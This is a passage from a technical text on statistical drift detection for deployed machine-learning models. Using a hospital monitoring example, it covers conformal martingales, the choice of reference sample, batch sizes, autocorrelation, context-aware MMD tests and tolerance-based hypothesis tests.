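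Separate batch tests lose little compared with restarted bets when one batch can reveal the change, but a lot when it takes many batches. Suppose the hospital multiplies its account once a night by the product of the 300 patients' multipliers and restarts nightly with C = 365. If the share of patients over 65 rises from 30% to 36%, detection takes about three nights, the same as with a one-sided nightly test that has an average run length of 365 nights. If the share rises only to 33%, a bet designed for that change takes about nine nights and the nightly test about 18. Both calculations treat the old share as known.

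Evans and G'Sell use the same recursions to detect label shift without labels. If the model's output a(x) is the true probability of the positive class before the change, and the share of positives rises from π to π′, the right multiplier is

(π′/π − (1 − π′)/(1 − π)) · a(x) + (1 − π′)/(1 − π).

In a test for influenza rising from 10% to 30% of patients, a patient with a high fever and a 25% predicted probability of influenza multiplies the account by 1.33. A patient without a high fever, whose predicted probability is about 5%, multiplies it by 0.89. The formula relies on label shift and a well-calibrated classifier. If the predicted probabilities are wrong, the average multiplier may differ from 1 and the guarantee is lost.

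### Weighted conformal martingales for deployed models

A standard conformal account reacts to harmless covariate shift as readily as to real drift. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) changes the null hypothesis to allow covariate shift that the monitor can correct for. It weights each earlier observation in the p-value in proportion to g(x)/f(x), the density of its input after the shift divided by the density before. If the care homes send more elderly patients, the prediction errors of elderly October patients count for more. If only P(X) has changed and the weights are right, the p-values are uniform again and the account doesn't grow.

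The program runs two tests at once, each accumulating evidence of change. The first monitors only the inputs. When its evidence passes a threshold, the program starts to estimate weights with a classifier that distinguishes old inputs from new ones. The second test uses these weights to compute p-values for the prediction errors, and it raises the alarm. If both tests have found evidence of change, the diagnosis is a covariate shift too extreme to correct. If only the second has, the diagnosis is real drift. Support for real drift is weak if the input test has little power, because that test may have missed a change in the inputs.

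On medical spending data with a covariate shift that did not harm coverage, the standard account raised unnecessary alarms when averaged over 200 simulated runs, while the weighted account stayed low. For real drift, Prinster and colleagues measured the average number of observations between the change and the alarm. The first two columns of results are for a stream-wide false-alarm probability of at most 1%, and the other three are for an average run length of 20,000.

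| Dataset | Weighted account | Risk test of Podkopaev and Ramdas | Weighted account, restarted | Risk test, restarted | Risk test, restarted, batches of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 | 197 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 | 241 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 | 289 |

The weighted account detected changes three to five times as fast as the risk test when neither restarted, but most of that advantage disappeared with restarts. The risk test used only whether each label fell inside the model's prediction interval, and its null hypothesis allows any change that leaves the proportion inside the same. The account uses the full ranking of the errors and may react to such changes. Processing the risk test in batches of 50 added 85 to 96 observations to the detection delay but required much less computation.

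The guarantee holds only under certain conditions. Early versions of the paper claimed that the weighted p-values are independent whenever the weights are right. Prinster and colleagues later found a counterexample with three observations and added the condition that each new observation may depend on the set of past values but not on their order. The covariate shift they test for meets this condition. The weights must also be exact, but the program estimates them, so an alarm may mean only that the estimate is poor. To save computation, the program also stops adding new observations to the comparison set once it starts using weights. Comparing every later observation with the same fixed set makes the ranks dependent, so the 1% bound does not strictly cover the version in the experiments.

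## Choosing the reference sample and the batch size

The hospital's nightly test compares every batch with the same October sample, a fixed comparison set like the one that makes the WATCH monitor lose its exact bound. The choice of reference records and the number of patients in a batch affect the error rates as much as the test statistic does. To keep the arithmetic simple, the examples below use a feature with a known standard deviation of 1 and a two-sided z-test. At level 0.05, this test rejects when the batch and reference means differ by more than 1.96 standard errors.

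### Fixed, growing, sliding and pooled references

Hinder and colleagues sort detectors by how they keep their reference. A fixed reference stays the same until someone resets it. A growing reference adds each new batch to the old data. A sliding reference keeps its size and moves along the stream. Most of the detectors in their overview use a sliding reference. Some detectors store no old records and compare new data with a model fitted to the old data, so retraining the model also replaces the reference.

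Each choice gives the test a different null hypothesis. Suppose an ageing sensor raises the feature's mean by 0.01 standard deviations every night, starting right after the ten October days. The table shows the probability that a level-0.05 test rejects on a given night, with 300 patients per batch.

| Reference | Null hypothesis: tonight's distribution equals | Night 10 | Night 20 | Night 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
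| Fixed: the ten October days | October's | 38% | 91% | over 99% |
| Growing: October and every night since | the average of all past data | 25% | 63% | 90% |
| Sliding: the previous ten nights | the average of the last ten nights | 15% | 15% | 15% |

The sliding reference moves with the drift, so tonight's mean is always 0.055 above the average of the previous ten nights, however far both have moved from October. If the hospital uses the significance level that gives one false alarm a year, the sliding test rejects on only about 2% of nights, while the fixed test's rejection rate reaches 97% by night 30. The growing reference follows the drift only partly, and in the long run the gap between tonight's mean and the reference mean approaches half of the total change.

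After a sudden change, a test against a fixed reference keeps rejecting until someone intervenes. A test against the previous ten nights can detect the change only during the first ten nights, because after that the reference consists entirely of changed data. A hospital that dismisses the first alarm may therefore think the problem has gone away when the alarms stop.

When drift is slow, each window also mixes data from different stages of the change. In an example from *The Window Dilemma*, the mean of a normal variable rises steadily from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. If the monitor splits this period into two windows, their averages differ by about 5, half of the true change. Because the rise is steady, this holds wherever the split falls. An early split represents the starting distribution well but the final one poorly, and a late split does the reverse.

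A pooled reference merges data from several periods. Suppose 26% of patients are over 65 in October and 34% in January, and the hospital merges 3,000 records from each. The null hypothesis is then that tonight's patients come from a mixture in which 30% are over 65. Ordinary nights in either month don't match this mixture, so the test at level 0.05 rejects about 31% of normal October nights. It also has no power against a fault that moves January's share to 30%. A pooled reference is appropriate only if each batch also draws on all the conditions in the pool.

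An alarm is therefore always relative to the reference. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) ran a detector on 45 fault-free datasets, 15 at each of three levels of demand, using a reference from only one level. The detector raised an alarm on 29 of the 45 datasets, but 64% is not its false-alarm rate, because all 29 were at the other two levels. Those alarms correctly indicated that demand differed from the reference, although nothing was broken. The detector raised no alarms on the 15 datasets at the reference level, which is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 18%.

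Bad data can contaminate any kind of reference. If a faulty thermometer added one standard deviation to the readings on one of the ten October days, the fixed reference would be off by 0.1 standard deviations, and the test would reject about a third of the good nights that follow. A sliding reference recovers once the day drops out of the window, but until then the day can cause alarms on normal batches, as happened in the simulation by Lan Luo and colleagues. A growing reference never drops the day, although the day's influence shrinks.

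Some monitors add a batch to the reference sample only if it raised no alarm. In *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024) warn that such self-starting charts, which can begin after a few observations, need strict assumptions that may be impossible to verify, and that their performance depends on the early estimates. A slow drift also still shifts the reference, because most of the early drifting batches pass the test and are added to it.

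Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend reviewing a fixed reference regularly. The analyst estimates the parameters from recent data that raised no alarm, compares them with the original estimates, and updates the reference only if the difference matters in practice and the process looks stable. They also advise removing unusual values from a reference sample only if there is a known cause, since deleting valid data biases the estimates.

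A fixed reference suits the hospital's main question of whether patients still resemble those on whom it validated the classifier. A second test with a sliding reference is useful for locating recent changes. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), which tests for drift in e-commerce data, uses both designs on different datasets. According to the paper, the fixed version also needs much less computation.

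### Why false alarms cluster

A fixed reference sample differs from the true distribution by chance, and that difference is the same for every batch. With 200 reference observations, batches of 200 and a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the two means has a standard error of √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1, so a test at the 5% level rejects when the means differ by more than 0.196. The reference mean alone has a standard error of 0.071. If it is exactly right, an unchanged batch causes a false alarm only when its mean is more than 0.196 from the true mean, or 2.77 of its own standard errors, which is rare. If the reference mean is two standard errors too high, a batch mean only 0.055 too low causes a false alarm.

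The per-batch false-alarm rate therefore depends on the reference in use.

| Error in the reference mean | 200 reference, 200 per batch | 3,000 reference, 300 per batch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| One standard error | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| Two standard errors | 22% | 8.1% |
| Average over all references | 5% | 5% |

As with the screening test of Lan Luo and colleagues, the 5% level is an average over possible reference samples. With 200 reference observations, the false alarm rate is below about 1.8% for half of the possible samples, above 5% for roughly a quarter, and at least 21% for one in twenty. The hospital can't tell from its reference sample whether the false alarm rate is low or high.

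False alarms therefore cluster in streams whose reference samples happen to be unrepresentative. After one false alarm, the next unchanged batch has about an 18% chance of raising another, rather than 5%. Over 30 unchanged nights, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 51%, compared with 79% for independent tests, although the expected number is 1.5 in both cases. The average run length, or the expected number of nights until a false alarm, also depends on the reference. It is about 180 nights if the reference mean is exact and less than five if it is off by two standard errors.

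*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) analyses the same effect when each new observation gets a p-value from its rank among n reference scores. Any two such p-values have a correlation of 1/(n + 2), even after the same transformation is applied to both. This correlation is tiny, but a batch contains many pairs, so the sum of m transformed p-values has about 1 + m/n times the variance it would have if they were independent.

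Fisher's combination test, which adds the logarithms of the p-values, wrongly assumes that they are independent, so it rejects too often. When both samples are large, its false-alarm rate at a nominal 5% depends only on m/n. The rate is about 5.8% when the reference is ten times as large as the batch, 12% when they are the same size, and 20.5% when the batch is three times as large. The z-test above avoids this error because its standard error includes the reference's variation, but this corrects only the average false-alarm rate.

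Some procedures remain valid despite this dependence. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that p-values from a shared reference have a form of positive dependence under which the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate. Conformal test martingales use independent p-values instead, but getting them requires a growing reference, which comes to include data from after a change.

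### Larger references and stricter thresholds

The simplest remedy is a larger reference. The last column of the table applies to any reference ten times the size of the batch, because only the ratio of the two sizes matters. But at stricter levels, the same error in the reference raises the false alarm rate by a larger factor. If the hospital sets the level for one false alarm a year on average, and its 3,000 records are off by two standard errors, it will get a false alarm about every 165 nights.

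Zwetsloot and colleagues reach the same conclusion for control charts, writing that a chart generally needs an impractically large reference sample to perform almost as if the true parameters were known. *On the Design of Control Charts with Guaranteed Conditional Performance* adds that the variation between reference samples is small only for very large samples, even when the type of distribution is known.

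The other remedy is a threshold that is valid for most references. In the example with 200 observations on each side, 90% of reference means lie within 1.645 standard errors of the true mean. Keeping the false-alarm rate at or below 5% for all of these requires raising the critical value from 1.96 to 2.33, which is the same as testing at level 0.02. This reduces power. For example, the chance of detecting a shift that the original test detects 80% of the time falls to about 68%.

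Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, find such thresholds for charts without a simple formula:

1. Estimate the unchanged distribution from the reference data, and choose the threshold that would be right if this estimate were exact.
2. Draw an artificial reference sample from the estimated distribution, and estimate the chart's parameters again from it.
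3. Find the threshold that someone who trusted the artificial sample would choose, and the threshold that this chart really needs on data from the estimated distribution. Record the difference.
4. Repeat this many times, and raise the threshold from step 1 by a margin that would have been enough in 90% of the repetitions.

Gandy and Kvaløy tested the adjustment on a CUSUM chart for normal data with a target average run length of 100. With 50 past observations and no adjustment, the chart reached its target for only about half of the reference samples, and for more than 20% of them the average run length was below 50. With the adjustment, about 90% reached the target, and detection took only slightly longer. The artificial samples have to come from a realistic distribution. The guarantee failed when they assumed normal data but the real data were exponential. Resampling the past observations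 worked well, particularly with 500 of them.

Gandy and Kvaløy show that matters get worse if the threshold is instead chosen so that the run length, averaged over all references, equals 100. A few references happen to give very long runs, which raise the average, so the correction lowers the threshold and gives more users a chart with frequent false alarms.

Bates and colleagues construct p-values that, with a chosen probability such as 90%, are valid for the particular reference in use at all levels simultaneously. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) gives a newer construction that finds the adjustment to the ordinary p-values by simulation. Tests of separate new observations are independent given the reference, so any procedure for independent tests then applies. The adjusted p-values are larger than the ordinary ones, which can reduce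 power.

### How many observations a batch needs

If the mean shifts by δ standard deviations, a two-sided z-test at level 0.05 has 80% power when the batch size n and the reference size m satisfy

1/n + 1/m = δ² / (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ δ² / 7.85.

The 1.96 comes from the level and the 0.84 from the power. To detect a shift of 0.2 with a very large reference, the batch needs about 196 observations. If the reference and the batch are the same size, each needs about 392. With the hospital's 3,000 records as the reference, a batch of 210 is enough, but with 300 records the batch would need 567. If the reference has fewer than 196 observations, no batch is large enough, because the error in the reference mean alone is too big.

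The number of observations needed is proportional to the inverse square of the shift, so a shift of 0.1 needs four times as many as a shift of 0.2. A rise from 30% to 36% in the share of patients over 65 is a shift of about 0.13, and detecting it with 80% power takes about 540 patients, or nearly two nights of data. A stricter significance level also requires more observations. At the level set for one false alarm a year, detecting a shift of 0.2 takes about 369 observations instead of 196.

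The formula covers one mean, so tests on many features at once usually need simulation to find the sample size. *Unsupervised and explainable authorization of change point in multivariate industrial data* (2026) reports such simulations for several two-sample tests. In one scenario with a shifted mean, the detection rate rose with the window length up to about 150 observations. With short windows, the rate was low and fell further as the number of features grew. A length that worked well for one statistic did not necessarily suit another.

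### Batch size and detection delay

A larger batch gives the test more power but takes longer to fill, so it may not detect drift sooner. A fair comparison of batch sizes fixes the false alarm rate per observation, because at the same level per batch, a monitor with smaller batches runs more tests and so raises more false alarms. For an average of one false alarm per 4,000 observations, the test on each batch of n observations needs level n/4,000.

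If the change occurs at the start of a batch, the alarm takes 1/power batches on average, so the expected delay is n divided by the power. The table assumes a very large reference sample.

| Batch size | Level | Power for a shift of 0.2 | Expected delay, shift of 0.2 | Shift of 0.4 | Shift of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0125 | 14% | 359 | 79 | about 1,340 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 40% | 247 | 104 | 927 |
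| 200 | 0.05 | 81% | 248 | 200 | 683 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 99% | 404 | 400 | 626 |

For a shift of 0.2, the delay is shortest with a batch size of about 150, where it is about 233 observations and the power is 64%. Smaller batches do worse because each test ignores all earlier batches, so if the test on a batch of 50 narrowly fails to reject, that batch contributes nothing to the next test. Doubling the size from 50 to 100 almost triples the power and shortens the delay. Doubling it from 200 to 400 adds only 18 percentage points of power, because power can't exceed 100%, while the wait for each test doubles.

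The best batch size depends on the smallest shift that matters to the user. It is near 50 for a shift of 0.4 and closer to 400 for a shift of 0.1. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) repeats the usual advice to use small windows for sudden changes and large windows for gradual ones. According to the table, the size of the change also matters, since even a sudden shift of 0.1 calls for a large batch.

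Even with the best batch size, a chart of separate batches detects drift more slowly because it discards evidence from earlier batches. A pair of CUSUM charts on individual observations, one for each direction and both designed for a shift of 0.2, would have a delay of about 205 observations at the same false-alarm rate. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that CUSUM is faster because it considers every possible time of change, which a chart of separate batches does not. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend running both kinds of chart together, because separate batches are better at catching large shifts and isolated outliers.

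### Changes inside a batch and several window lengths

Changes usually begin partway through a batch. If the mean shifts by 0.2 halfway through a batch of 200, the batch average shifts by only 0.1, and the power drops from 81% to 29%. However, the rest of that batch takes less time to arrive than a full batch would. Averaged over all positions within a batch, the expected delay from the change to the alarm is still shortest for the middle batch sizes, at about 261 observations for a batch of 100 and 262 for 200, compared with about 366 for both 50 and 400.

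Zwetsloot and colleagues criticize papers that measure delay only for changes at the start of monitoring, since some methods detect those quickly but do badly on later changes. For batch tests with a fixed reference, the timing of the change makes little difference, except that a change partway through a batch leaves some pre-change data in that batch and dilutes the change. For a growing reference, the difference can be large, because the reference is bigger when the change comes later, so changed data takes longer to dominate it.

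A user who doesn't know the size of the shift can test at several window lengths. Çadırcı and Singull (2026), in *Bootstrap-Calibrated Spectral Divergence Tests for Online Detection of Covariance Matrix Changes*, divide a total false-alarm probability α among the lengths and then among the tests at each length. If N is the planned number of observations, a window of length k gets the level

αₖ = α ωₖ / Lₖ, with Lₖ = N/k rounded up,

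where the weights ωₖ add up to 1. The union bound then limits the probability of any false alarm to α. For equal weights, the level is proportional to the window length, as in the table above. The bound counts only Lₖ tests per length, so it covers windows that follow one another but not windows that move forward one observation at a time. Their thresholds come from simulated normal data with a newly drawn reference in every round, so the bound is again an average over references.

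Adding a second batch length delays detection only modestly compared with using the better length alone. Suppose the monitor tests batches of 100 and of 400 and splits an allowance of one false alarm per 4,000 observations equally between them. It detects a shift of 0.4 after at most about 107 observations on average, compared with 104 for batches of 100 alone and 400 for batches of 400 alone. For a shift of 0.1, the average is at most about 775, compared with 927 for batches of 100 alone and 626 for batches of 400 alone. Using two lengths therefore protects against a bad guess about the size of the shift, but each additional length lowers the significance level of the tests at all the others.

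For users who want a single batch size, Çadırcı and Singull compute how many batches are needed to detect a given change with a chosen probability, and pick the size with the smallest total number of observations. They call this total the expected delay, but it is the time by which detection is likely, not the average time. The number of batches must be whole, so a small change in the target probability can change the choice. With the powers in the table, batches of 200 are best for a target of 80%, needing 200 observations compared with 400 for batches of 100 or 400. At a target of 90%, two batches of 200 are needed, which ties with one batch of 400. Dividing the batch size by the power avoids these jumps.

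## When observations are dependent or vary for harmless reasons

The batch-size calculations assume that every patient is an independent draw from one distribution, which is rarely true of real streams. When observations depend on each other, a batch's average varies more than it would if they were independent. When the distribution changes with the weekday or the weather, the null hypothesis is false even on nights when nothing is wrong.

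### How streams depart from independent draws

Autocorrelation is the tendency of nearby observations to resemble each other. During a local outbreak, for instance, feverish patients arrive in runs.

Repeated observations from the same person have a similar effect. Suppose the hospital tested 300 heart-rate readings, ten from each of 30 patients, and two readings from the same patient had a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average would be 1 + 9 · 0.5 = 5.5 times what independent readings would give, so the average would be only as precise as one from about 55 independent readings. Taking more readings per patient would hardly help, because the average from 30 such patients can never be more precise than one from 60 independent readings. A small group of people can also differ from the reference data. The Alibi Detect tutorial *Context-aware drift detection on ECGs* describes a heartbeat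 monitor trained on people of all ages, at rest and running. In use it follows individual people, whose heartbeats naturally differ from that mixture.

Daily and weekly cycles change who is in the batch, as when more children come to the hospital on Saturdays.

Systems upstream of the monitor can also filter the data. In the earlier example, the classifier finds 45 of 60 influenza patients and wrongly flags 45 others, for an error rate of 20%. If the laboratory tested only the 90 flagged patients, the observed error rate would be 50%, and the 15 missed cases would never appear. A comparison with fully labelled October data would then raise an alarm every night. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, describe the same problem in lending, where a lender sees repayment outcomes only for the applicants it accepts.

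### What autocorrelation does to a z-test

Suppose the hospital tests the mean of one feature with a known standard deviation of 1 and a very large reference sample. The correlation between consecutive patients is 0.5, and it halves with each further place in the queue. The variance of the mean of n patients is then approximately

(1/n) · (1 + 2 · (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …)) = 3/n.

A batch of 200 estimates the mean only about as precisely as 67 independent patients would. A z-test that assumes independence rejects when the batch mean is 1.96 assumed standard errors from the reference. The true standard error is √3 times as large, so the threshold is only 1.13 true standard errors away, and an unchanged batch exceeds it about 26% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A larger batch does not lower this rate, because the variance is 3 times the assumed value at every batch size. At stricter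 levels, the false alarm rate exceeds the intended rate by a larger factor. At the level meant to give one false alarm a year, the hospital would get one about every 12 nights.

The factor depends on more than the correlation between neighbours. If only consecutive patients were correlated, it would be 2. Prati and de Faria measured it on two real streams for a classifier that they did not update, using an average that gives older observations less weight. For the classifier's errors on Elec2, a widely used electricity dataset, the factor was 8.8, which makes a nominal 5% test reject about half the time without drift. On a dataset of airline flights it was only 1.04. For recall (the true positive rate) on Elec2 it was 20.8. Extrapolating from neighbouring observations gave only 5.3, because the real correlations faded more slowly than the extrapolation assumed. Real drift may account for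 part of the measured factors, since Prati and de Faria could not fully separate it from correlation.

Popular benchmarks do not expose this problem. *CaDrift* (2026) tested data from three standard synthetic stream generators (RandomRBF, SEA and Sine) and found no serial correlation in the features or the labels. A detector can therefore keep its false-alarm rate on all three and still fail on a stream like Elec2.

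### Repairs and their assumptions

A permutation test requires exchangeable records. Shuffling correlated records individually destroys the correlation, so the test statistic varies too little across shuffles. Block permutation divides the data into blocks of consecutive observations and shuffles the blocks whole. It assumes that dependence between blocks is negligible and that every block has the same joint distribution when nothing has changed. In the example above, blocks of 20 reduce the false-alarm rate from 26% to about 6%, and blocks of 10 reduce it to about 7%.

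Another repair keeps the z-test but replaces the ordinary variance with the long-run variance, which is the variance plus the covariances at all distances in both directions. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (Heinrichs, 2023) estimates it from the differences between the sums of neighbouring blocks. The method assumes that the dependence is stable over time and fades exponentially. It also needs a lot of data, because short blocks miss part of the dependence. For 200 observations with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours, the paper's rule gives blocks of about four, and the estimate averages about 1.6 when the true value is 3. A z-test that used this estimate would still reject about 15% of unchanged batches. In the paper's simulations, the correlation between neighbours was at most 0.4.

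Thinning keeps only every k-th observation. If we keep every fifth patient, the correlation between neighboring kept patients is 0.03 and the false-alarm rate is about 6%. The test loses power because it uses only 40 patients, while the full batch holds as much information as 67 independent ones. Thinning relies on dependence fading with distance, so it does not remove an influence that all of a day's patients share.

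When observations share an influence, such as the same patient, family or day, the test should compare one value per cluster, and the clusters must be independent of each other. Suppose the weather shifts each day's true mean by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. The ordinary test of tonight's 300 patients against 3,000 from ten October days then rejects on about 33% of nights when nothing else has changed. A t-test comparing tonight's average with the ten October daily averages brings the false alarm rate back to the chosen level, if the daily averages are roughly normal. But it detects a shift of 0.2 only about 30% of the time, whereas the ordinary test would detect it about 91% of the time if there were no day effects.

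Shuffling whole days avoids the normal assumption, but the hospital has too few days of data to reach a small p-value. With tonight and 10 reference days, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 9%. A test at level 0.05 needs at least 19 reference days, and limiting false alarms to an average of one a year needs 364.

Dependence between batches makes this worse. If the daily effects have a correlation of 0.5 from one day to the next, ten consecutive October days give about as much information as four independent days. Ten days spaced eight days apart would give almost as much as ten independent days, and would include every weekday. Bonferroni corrections across nights remain valid under such dependence, provided each night's test has the right level.

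The analyst can also model the dependence. Pre-whitening subtracts from each observation the part that earlier ones predict, here half of the previous value. The remainders are uncorrelated, but a lasting shift in the mean is only half as large in them, so the batch is again equivalent to about 67 independent patients. *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2026) tested this approach on network traffic. Pre-whitening found more small changes than a detector that assumed independence, and a detector with the dependence built into its test statistic found the most changes overall, with similar or shorter delays. The extra detections are an improvement only if they are real changes, which is hard to establish on such data.

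Dependence can even make it unclear what counts as drift. In *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) describe a process that starts at +1 or −1 with equal probability and changes sign once, at a random moment. The value at any moment is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so its distribution never changes. Yet anyone watching a single run sees an abrupt, lasting change. They suggest defining drift in dependent data as a change that the model cannot handle without retraining. A seasonal cycle that the model already handles would then not count as drift.

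### Why a test of equality can ask the wrong question

Cobb and Van Looveren make a related argument about independent data. Training data usually cover far more conditions than a small batch of recent data, so the two differ in ways that the model's owner expects and accepts. In one of their examples, a model recognizes skin lesions in patients whose ages vary through the day. This variation is harmless because the model has learned from patients of all ages, but a broken camera would matter. In another, a model classifies photographs of animals, and a test against a reference that includes daytime pictures would raise an alarm at every step during the night. Monitoring accuracy does not solve this, because accuracy may also vary predictably with the light.

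Suppose 50% of children and 20% of adults at the hospital have a high fever. Children make up 20% of October's patients and 40% of Saturday's, so the share with a high fever rises from 26% to 32%. The nightly test at level 0.05 raises an alarm on about 61% of normal Saturdays. People often respond to such alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, which also makes it more likely to miss the changes they care about.

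The same mixture can hide a fault. If a faulty thermometer lowers the share of high fevers recorded among children to 35%, the overall Saturday share is exactly 26%, which leaves no difference for the test to detect. A test on the children alone would detect the fault with about 86% power.

### Conditioning on context

Comparing children with children works when there are a few clear groups. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) generalizes this comparison to any context, meaning a variable whose distribution the user allows to change. The context could be the time of day, the weather, the probability that a record belongs to some group, or the model's own prediction. The null hypothesis is that, for every context that occurs in the batch, the monitored data have the same distribution given that context as the reference data. In a typical use, described in Alibi Detect's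 *Context-aware drift detection on news articles*, an election raises the share of political articles, which a topic classifier handles well.

The method adapts the MMD test:

1. The program sets aside a quarter of the batch's contexts.
2. For each of these, it computes an MMD in which records with similar contexts get most of the weight. The average of these values is the statistic.
3. It fits a classifier that estimates, from the context alone, the probability that a record belongs to the batch.
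4. It randomly reassigns every record to the batch or the reference with that probability, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this many times to get a p-value.

A plain shuffle would spread the contexts evenly across the artificial batches, making an ordinary Saturday look extreme. The weighted reassignment in step 4 avoids this by keeping roughly the right number of children in each artificial batch.

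In the first experiment, the monitored value depended on a normally distributed context, and the context's standard deviation fell from 1 to 0.5 in the batch. With 1,000 records in each sample, at least 96% of the ordinary MMD test's p-values were 0.04 or lower, so that test nearly always raised a false alarm. The context-aware test's p-values were about as close to uniform as could be expected from 100 runs.

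The experiments measured power by AUC, the probability that a changed batch gets a smaller p-value than an unchanged one. The main alternative drew a subset of the reference with matching contexts and then ran an ordinary MMD test. When the batch had two clusters of contexts and only one of them had changed, by a quarter of a standard deviation, the context-aware test had an AUC of 0.80 with 1,024 records per sample, compared with 0.68 for the subset method.

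Another experiment used photographs in six broad classes, with the model's predictions as the context. When the images changed in one class, the context-aware test reached an AUC of 0.95 with 1,024 images, compared with 0.65 for the ordinary test. With 128 images, neither did much better than guessing. When the images changed in all six classes, both tests were perfect with 1,024 images.

These results come from independent draws with artificial changes. The method assumes that records are independent given their contexts, so it does not correct for autocorrelation. Every context in the batch must also occur in the reference. If the context is outdoor temperature, for example, an October reference cannot be used to test a January batch. The published p-value omits the 1 usually added to the numerator and denominator, so with 100 reassignments it is zero too often for a monitor meant to raise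 one false alarm a year.

The choice of context matters most. Conditioning on age hides any increase in the share of elderly patients, as intended, but conditioning on measured body temperature would also hide the error of a thermometer that reads one degree too high.

### The argument of *The Window Dilemma*

*The Window Dilemma* questions drift detection as a whole and calls it ill-posed. Its argument runs as follows:

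1. Each observation in a stream may come from its own distribution, and drift means that the distributions at two moments differ.
2. A detector has no access to those distributions. It compares two windows of observations.
3. The windows represent the two moments well only if the split between them is in the right place, and finding that place requires knowledge of the distributions.
4. An alarm is therefore a fact about the chosen windows, and not necessarily about the process.
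5. Nobody can check the alarm on a real stream, because no record exists of when drift really happened.
6. Better accuracy after an alarm does not confirm it either. A detector with frequent alarms retrains its model often on recent data, which helps in an autocorrelated stream whether or not there was drift.

*Learning from Data Streams* (2022) supports the second premise. It notes that definitions of drift are precise only relative to a hypothetical true distribution.

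The experiments compared 22 methods on 11 real or partly real streams of 1,600 to 581,012 observations. Ten of the methods paired a simple classifier with one of five detectors, including DDM and ADWIN, and reset the classifier after each alarm. The best of these ten had a median accuracy rank of 9. A random forest retrained at regular intervals on all past data, without any detector, had a median rank of 3. The best method overall, with a median rank of 2, was an adaptive forest that uses detectors, but it could learn from each observation as soon as it arrived. When it and another online forest could update only on the same schedule as the periodically retrained forests, one of the two periodically retrained forests was the most accurate on every stream.

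The results also show how much autocorrelation these streams contain. On the electricity data, predicting that each label would match the previous one was right 84.8% of the time, more often than either periodically retrained forest. On a dataset of forest cover types, this rule was 91.4% accurate, the highest of all 22 methods.

### Which tests the argument defeats

The first four premises are a strong objection to detectors that search for a split and then report that the distribution changed at that moment, and to comparisons of two sliding windows whose lengths nobody has justified. They do not invalidate a batch test with a stated reference, because its null hypothesis is about the windows being compared. The hospital is testing whether tonight's patients come from the same distribution as October's. If it replaces October with the last ten nights, it may get a different result because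 it is testing a different hypothesis.

This question has a definite answer even if the distribution also changes within the windows. Hinder and colleagues define a window as a period of time, and its distribution as the average distribution over that period. If the data are independent, the observed averages converge to that distribution as the sample grows. Averages from a single dependent stream may not converge to it, and a longer window does not help if the process is also drifting.

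Stating the reference is therefore not enough when observations are dependent. In the weather example, tonight's mean does differ from October's by a small random amount. If the hospital wants to know whether tonight differs from those ten days, the ordinary test's rejection is correct. If it wants to know whether the process that generates days has changed, it needs the test on daily averages.

The fifth premise is too strong for a monitor in use. The hospital can ask whether the care homes have started to send more residents, inspect a thermometer or wait for the laboratory results. Such checks are much harder on the old public datasets that most evaluations use.

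The experiments measured accuracy after retraining, not false alarms or delays. By the paper's own sixth premise, accuracy is not evidence that a detector has found drift, so it is not evidence that detection is impossible either. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that alarms are a poor way to decide when to retrain if retraining on a schedule takes few resources.

*Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) also separates the two goals. In 14 of 29 model-detector combinations, the number of correct alarms was significantly correlated with the model's error, and in 12 of those 14, more correct alarms went with higher error. The result depends on the definition of a correct alarm, which here included any alarm within 200 observations before or after the change, even though an alarm before the change cannot be a response to it.

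### Large batches and trivial differences

Even with perfectly chosen windows, a test of equality can reject because of a harmless difference, since no two real periods have exactly the same distribution. Heinrichs gives the example of a model whose accuracy falls from 95% to 94.9% or 94.99%. With a known baseline, a test at level 0.05 needs about 373,000 labelled predictions to detect the fall to 94.9% with 80% power, and about 37 million to detect the fall to 94.99%. At 94.9% accuracy, a daily test on a million predictions would reject equality on more than 99% of days, although a drop of 0.1 percentage points would hardly be a reason to replace the model.

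As batches grow, the standard error falls and the smallest detectable difference shrinks towards zero. The p-value depends on both the size of the difference and the amount of data, so it does not indicate whether the difference matters. A stricter p-value threshold keeps the test from flagging trivial differences only until the batches grow again.

The remedy is to put the tolerance into the null hypothesis, as the tests for harmful shifts do. Heinrichs tests

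|μ(t) − μ₀| ≤ Δ,

where μ(t) is the model's quality at time t, μ₀ is the baseline and Δ is the largest deviation the owner accepts. A simple batch version rejects when the observed deviation exceeds Δ plus 1.645 standard errors. As the batch grows, this threshold approaches Δ instead of zero. With a tolerance of one percentage point and a million predictions, the test practically never rejects at 94.9%, but it rejects on more than 99% of days at 93.9%. With 300 predictions, the observed accuracy would have to fall below about 91.7%.

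Heinrichs extends this to a whole monitoring period by estimating a smooth curve of quality over time and raising the threshold to account for repeated checks. His bound on the probability of any false alarm holds only for large samples, a fixed end date and quality that changes smoothly. In his simulations of streams with constant quality and no tolerance, an uncorrected t-test on a moving window raised a false alarm in about 80% of streams, while the main version of his method did so in fewer than 5%. The test also rejects when quality improves by more than Δ, which he considers worth investigating.

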